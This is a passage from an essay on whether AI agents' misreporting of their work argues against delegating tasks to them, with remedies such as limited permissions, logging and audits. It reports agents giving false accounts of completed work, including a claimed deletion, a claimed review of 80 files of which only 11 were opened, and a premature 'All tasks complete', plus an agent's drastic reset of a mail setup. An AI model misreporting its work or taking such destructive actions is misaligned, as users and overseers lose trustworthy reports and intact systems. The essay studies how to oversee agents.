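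These objections seriously weaken the study as a test of OpenClaw's security in normal use. They matter less for the false claim of deletion, because an owner could have received it just as easily as a stranger. A missing tool is an ordinary obstacle, and the agent's model, Kimi K2.5, reported 96% of its failures as successes even in Lia and Dipta's clean tasks. But a person twice approved the reset after the agent had described it as drastic, so the agent was not the only cause of the damage to the mail setup.

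The case supports limiting an agent's permissions more than it supports banning delegation. An agent can draft an email for a person to send, or change a copy of a database that a person later puts into use. The user can then check the work before any loss occurs, and can apply the rule again.

### The comparison with employees

People misreport their work too, and organizations still delegate to them, with audits and supervision. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that managers of mixed teams of people and AI can still learn a lot from decades of experience managing people. One Useful Thing makes a similar case and suggests that instructions to an agent should specify what counts as "done" and what the agent must check before saying it has finished.

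Those practices can help, but audits of employees work partly through deterrence. Suppose an employee gains *G* from a false report and loses *D* if an audit exposes it. If the employer audits a share *a* of reports, the employee's expected loss from a false report exceeds the gain when *aD* > *G*. If *D* is a hundred times *G*, auditing one report in 50 is enough.

Auditing one in 50 of an agent's reports catches only about one in 50 of its hidden failures. The agent can't be fired for a false report, and the auditor's findings usually don't affect its next run. Audits put some pressure on the developer, which can use the findings in training and can lose customers to a competitor, but this pressure works too slowly to improve the current batch of reports.

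Accountability is also less clear with agents. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault for the mail reset lay with the person who requested it, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. An employer usually knows which employee signed a false report. A company that uses agents is still accountable to its customers, so it needs to name a person responsible for the agent's work and give that person time to check it.

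Agents can also produce reports faster than people can check them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, and that economic pressure will lead companies to use unverified work instead of slowing down. With the failure rates in the worked example, agents that attempted 100 jobs overnight would report 98 successes by morning. Checking them at an hour each would take about twelve people a full working day, whereas checking the work of an employee who finishes two jobs a day would take one person two hours.

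A company can monitor agents more closely than most employees would tolerate. It can record every command an agent runs and use a script to check all of the agent's claims about its actions against the record. This check is practical for claims such as "I ran the tests", though not for claims such as "the design is sound". To find out whether agents misreport more than people do, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and apply the same hidden checks.

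### Which tasks the objection covers

Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, told Goldman that the real skill is deciding which tasks can go to the agent entirely, which need a quick review, and which should stay with people. People can sort tasks by how much effort it takes to check the agent's work and how much harm a hidden failure would do.

Misreports are not a reason to avoid delegating a task when the user can easily and reliably check the result. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. The agent exchanged emails with the cleaner, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup, and told him when the clothes had been collected. He could have checked that report by looking to see whether the clothes were gone.

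However, an easy check can mislead if it covers only part of the task. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before making sure the indexes existed, so the user needed a test for that case too.

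The objection also fails when a hidden failure would do little harm. Shoham's example is an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and picks out interesting facts. The user can't easily confirm that it read them all, but loses little if it read only 6,000.

Misreports are a much stronger reason not to delegate when the work is hard to check and mistakes would be serious, as in a security audit or a review of medical records. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune about a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. According to Nolan, the agent reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. Checking a log can expose the false claim in seconds, but somebody still has to review the other 69 files.

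Even on such tasks, the agent's work can be useful if the user treats the report as a list of leads to check. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by looking at the code, whether or not the agent read everything it claimed to. But it isn't safe to approve the release just because the agent reported no other bugs.
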